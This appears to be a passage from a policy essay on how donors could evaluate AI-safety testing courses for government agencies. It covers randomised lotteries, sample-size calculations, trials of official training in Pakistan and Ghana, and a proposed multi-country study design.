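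The estimated effect also depends on whether we assume that, without the course, both groups' shares would have risen by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The untrained group's share doubled. If the trained group's share had also doubled without the course, it would have reached 40 percent, and the course's effect would be 10 points instead of 15. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

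A lottery avoids most of these problems. If 40 agencies apply for 20 places, the organiser can draw the winners at random and compare them with the losers. Because both groups applied and chance decided between them, they should on average be equally enthusiastic, rich and competent.

A lottery also depends on assumptions. One is that the winners don't affect the losers. If the winners share their course notes, the losers will improve too, which is good for safety but makes the course look less effective. Another is that the evaluator gets results from nearly everyone. If half the losers refuse to open their files, those that agree may be the ones with better safety practices.

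The main practical problem is the small number of agencies. Suppose that 12 of the 20 winners adopt routine testing and 7 of the 20 losers do. The shares are 60 and 35 percent, a difference of 25 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20), or about 15 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −5 to +55 points. Because this interval includes zero, the course might have had no effect.

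To detect a true difference of this size four times out of five, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the study would need about 59 agencies in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.25² ≈ 59

The 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of confidence and power. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many agencies. Few countries have 118 ministries and agencies that are all about to launch a chatbot, so a country usually can't run such a study alone.

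Some governments will refuse to turn applicants away. A phased rollout is easier to accept, because every agency gets the course and the lottery decides only the order. The evaluator compares agencies that have finished the course with those still waiting. This comparison works only if waiting agencies behave as they would have without the promise of a place. A ministry that expects a trainer in the spring might put off its own testing until then, which would exaggerate the effect of the course. Once every agency has taken the course, there is no comparison group left, so a quick rollout can't show whether the effect lasts.

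### What trials of official training have found

Some governments have agreed to assign officials to training at random. According to *Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020), Ghana's civil service delivered a new course to randomly chosen mid-level officials as part of its normal training programme for a year. In *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024), Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned senior Pakistani bureaucrats to AI education.

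The largest trial that involves AI took place in Pakistan's courts and is described in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026). The researchers helped build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani laws and judgments, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the chatbot and a course on using it, with six evening lectures and practical assignments. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. The groups were unequal because the judicial academy wanted more judges to have both the chatbot and the course on using it. Donors in AI safety might have to make a similar compromise.

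The course made a large difference to how much judges used the chatbot. Compared with judges who had no access, those who took the specific course logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts, while those who got the chatbot with the general course logged in only about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. The gap was still growing 40 weeks after the judges got access. Providing the tool without teaching people to use it did rather little to increase use, so the number of safety tools published may be a poor measure of whether assistance works.

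The computer logs were much more informative than the survey. The specific course raised the share of judges who described themselves as frequent users of generative AI by about 13 percentage points. But 55 percent of the group without access to JudgeGPT also described themselves that way, while at the start of the trial about a quarter of the judges had said they were familiar with tools such as ChatGPT. The questions differed, so these two figures aren't directly comparable, but without a comparison group the course would probably have been credited with a change that was happening anyway.

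The trial's researchers also estimated that courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent, in a district where a typical share of judges had taken the specific course. The rate of appeals didn't rise. The estimate for cases is less secure than the one for logins. Court records covered whole districts instead of individual judges, so the researchers had to use difference-in-differences, and they had only one year of data after the training.

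The course aimed mainly at productivity, but it also changed something close to a safety practice. Trained judges used the chatbot more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer and checking takes longer. Nobody penalised judges who kept asking such questions. But the safer uses were probably also more useful, so judges gave up little or nothing by changing. This supports the prediction that help spreads practices that require little sacrifice, but provides no evidence about practices that require a lot.

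A trial with Ghana's traffic police came closer to testing a costly practice, because an officer who stops taking bribes loses income. In *Proud to Belong*, Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts around Accra for a two-day course on ethics and professional identity. Twenty months later, officers in those districts had better attitudes towards citizens and cheated less in a game. In the game, each officer flipped a coin four times at home, reported the number of tails by phone, and received 10 cedis (nearly an hour's pay) for each one. Nobody else could see the coins, but honest officers should average two tails, so a group that reports many more must include some liars.

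The change in behaviour on the road didn't last as long. Officers in the chosen districts filed more cases, which led to more convictions and fines, but mostly in the first three months. Only 17 districts had usable records, so the estimate is uncertain. Still, a donor who relied on the survey would have reported a lasting success after the records had stopped showing one.

Harris and colleagues offered several explanations. The officers' group chats had gone quiet after the first few months. Drivers may have started to obey the law, leaving fewer offences to record. Senior officers may also have resisted the change. Lower-ranking officers in the chosen districts were less likely to be promoted than their counterparts elsewhere, which fits this last explanation. A junior official who delays a minister's chatbot could similarly miss out on promotion, so a study of AI training should also record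 what happens to trainees' careers.

Only about half the officers in the chosen districts attended the course. An evaluator still has to compare everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost, because those who attend are probably keener than those who don't. In the example with agencies, if half the winners stayed away, the expected difference would shrink from 25 points to 12.5, and the study would need about 240 agencies in each group instead of 59.

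Other trials suggest cheap ways to measure whether officials act on evidence. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) taught Pakistani deputy ministers to tell causes from correlations, while a comparison group studied a self-help book. The ministers then chose between funding deworming and building school computer labs. After they read a summary of a trial that showed long-term benefits from deworming, the share of trained ministers who chose it rose from 40 to 80 percent. The comparison group didn't respond to the evidence this way. The choice was an exercise, but it resembled one the ministers faced at the time. An AI safety trainer could similarly ask officials what they would do if an AI system failed a test two weeks before launch.

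The same researchers, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, also measured real acts in *Altruism in governance*. They found that training junior ministers in the usefulness of empathy doubled their blood donations, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. An evaluator could give an agency an equally specific reason to act, for example by telling it that the supplier has just updated its chatbot, and see whether anyone tests the chatbot again.

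It is also unclear whether to train individuals or whole teams. Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, compared training individual Ghanaian civil servants with training whole divisions, and found that individual training worked better 6 to 18 months later. The divisions tended to propose expensive reforms of the entire civil service instead of small changes they could make themselves. A course on AI testing could run into the same problem if it asks a ministry to write a strategy before the ministry has tested a chatbot.

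No published trial seems to have measured whether training leads officials to test an AI system before launch, or to delay one that fails.

### A study that donors could run

The UN's network of AI centres would be a convenient place to run such a trial, since fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February. If each country found ten agencies that planned to launch or replace a chatbot, the study would have 140 agencies, or 70 in each group. Each group could lose 11 agencies and still have the 59 it needs, as long as nearly all the agencies that won a place on the course took it.

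| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| −6 | The evaluators publish their plan and collect each agency's past launch and test dates |
| 0 | A lottery in each country gives five agencies the full course, help with writing questions, and computing time; the other five get a general course on AI |
| 6 | Both groups take the proficiency test with planted faults |
| 12 | Auditors count how many launches and updates each agency tested, and what it did about failures |
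| 18 | Money, computing time and contact with the trainers stop |
| 36 | Auditors repeat the month-12 checks, and an independent team tests a sample of the systems that each group launched |
| 37 | The comparison agencies get the full course |

The general course keeps the comparison fair, because both groups get a trainer's attention and a certificate. It also gives those who miss out on the full course a reason to stay in the study. They would still wait three years for a place, which some governments may find hard to accept. The best argument for the wait is that there are too few places for everyone, and nobody yet knows whether the course works.

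Publishing the evaluation plan in advance prevents evaluators from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the few that improved. They should name one main result, such as the share of agencies that test most of their launches, and state what difference they expect.

The checks are feasible. If an auditor needs two days per agency at the start, at month 12 and at month 36, the total is 840 days, or about four people working for a year. Testing the launched systems would be harder, because 200 systems from each group is nearly three per agency. To reach that number, evaluators would have to count major updates as launches. They would also need somewhat more than 200 per group, since systems from the same agency tend to resemble each other.

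The most valuable addition would be a third group that gets the same help with a condition attached, such as losing its computing time if it doesn't publish its test results. This would separate the effect of the help from that of the condition, which the IAEA's record can't do. But the condition may add a smaller effect than the course itself. To detect a rise from 60 to 75 percent, the study would need about 150 agencies in each group, or 450 in all. Several donors would have to pool their programmes to reach that number, so the smaller trial should come first.

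The check at month 36 comes a year and a half after the support ends, long enough for some trained staff to have left and for suppliers to have replaced most of the models. Agencies should agree at the start that auditors will return, but shouldn't learn the date. The auditors should count the tests and find out who runs them now, and whether that person took the course or learned from a colleague. They could also arrange with the minister and the supplier to install an update with a deliberate fault on a copy of the chatbot that the public can't reach, and see whether anyone finds the fault within a month.

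Suppose that at month 12, 60 percent of the trained agencies and 35 percent of the others test routinely, and by month 36 both figures are 35 percent. The donor would have paid for a temporary increase in testing but built no lasting ability. If the auditors find that the trained staff are still there but have no computing time, the next programme should spend more on computing and less on courses. If the staff have left and nobody has replaced them, more computing time wouldn't help.
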